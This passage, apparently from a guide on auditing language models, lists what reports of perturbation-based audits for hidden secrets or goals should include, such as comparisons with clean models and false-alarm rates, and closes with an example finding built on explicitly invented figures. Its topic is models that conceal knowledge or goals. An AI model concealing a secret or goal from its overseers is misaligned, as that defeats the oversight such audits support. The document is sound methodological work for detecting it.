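- the method, layer and strength, how the auditors chose them, and every other setting they tried
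- the exact questions, and whether they allowed the model to say that it had no secret
- what the auditors already suspected, and how many guesses they allowed themselves
- how many answers were coherent, and how many of those supported each candidate, including the ones the auditors rejected
- the same counts for clean models, twins and random perturbations, with the number of models as well as the number of answers
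- how often the method recovered a secret that the auditors had planted in a copy of the suspect
- how often the grader disagreed with people, separately for suspect and comparison models
- what the auditors predicted about the unperturbed model, and what they found
- the probability they gave to the claim before and after the test, with the false-alarm rate they assumed

The false-alarm rate is the only item that every audit needs. Auditors must estimate it for the kind of statement at issue, because a model that never invents a secret word may still invent a hidden goal. If they cannot, they should present the statement as a lead to investigate.

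With invented figures, the central finding of such a report might read: "At a perturbation strength we fixed in advance, the model named 'gold' in 65 of 240 coherent answers. Each of the 19 copies we had trained to hide other words named it in at most 6 of about 240 answers. We also asked the unperturbed model 50 times for a hint about a word of its choice, and 41 of the hints pointed to 'gold'. The highest number for any copy was 2."
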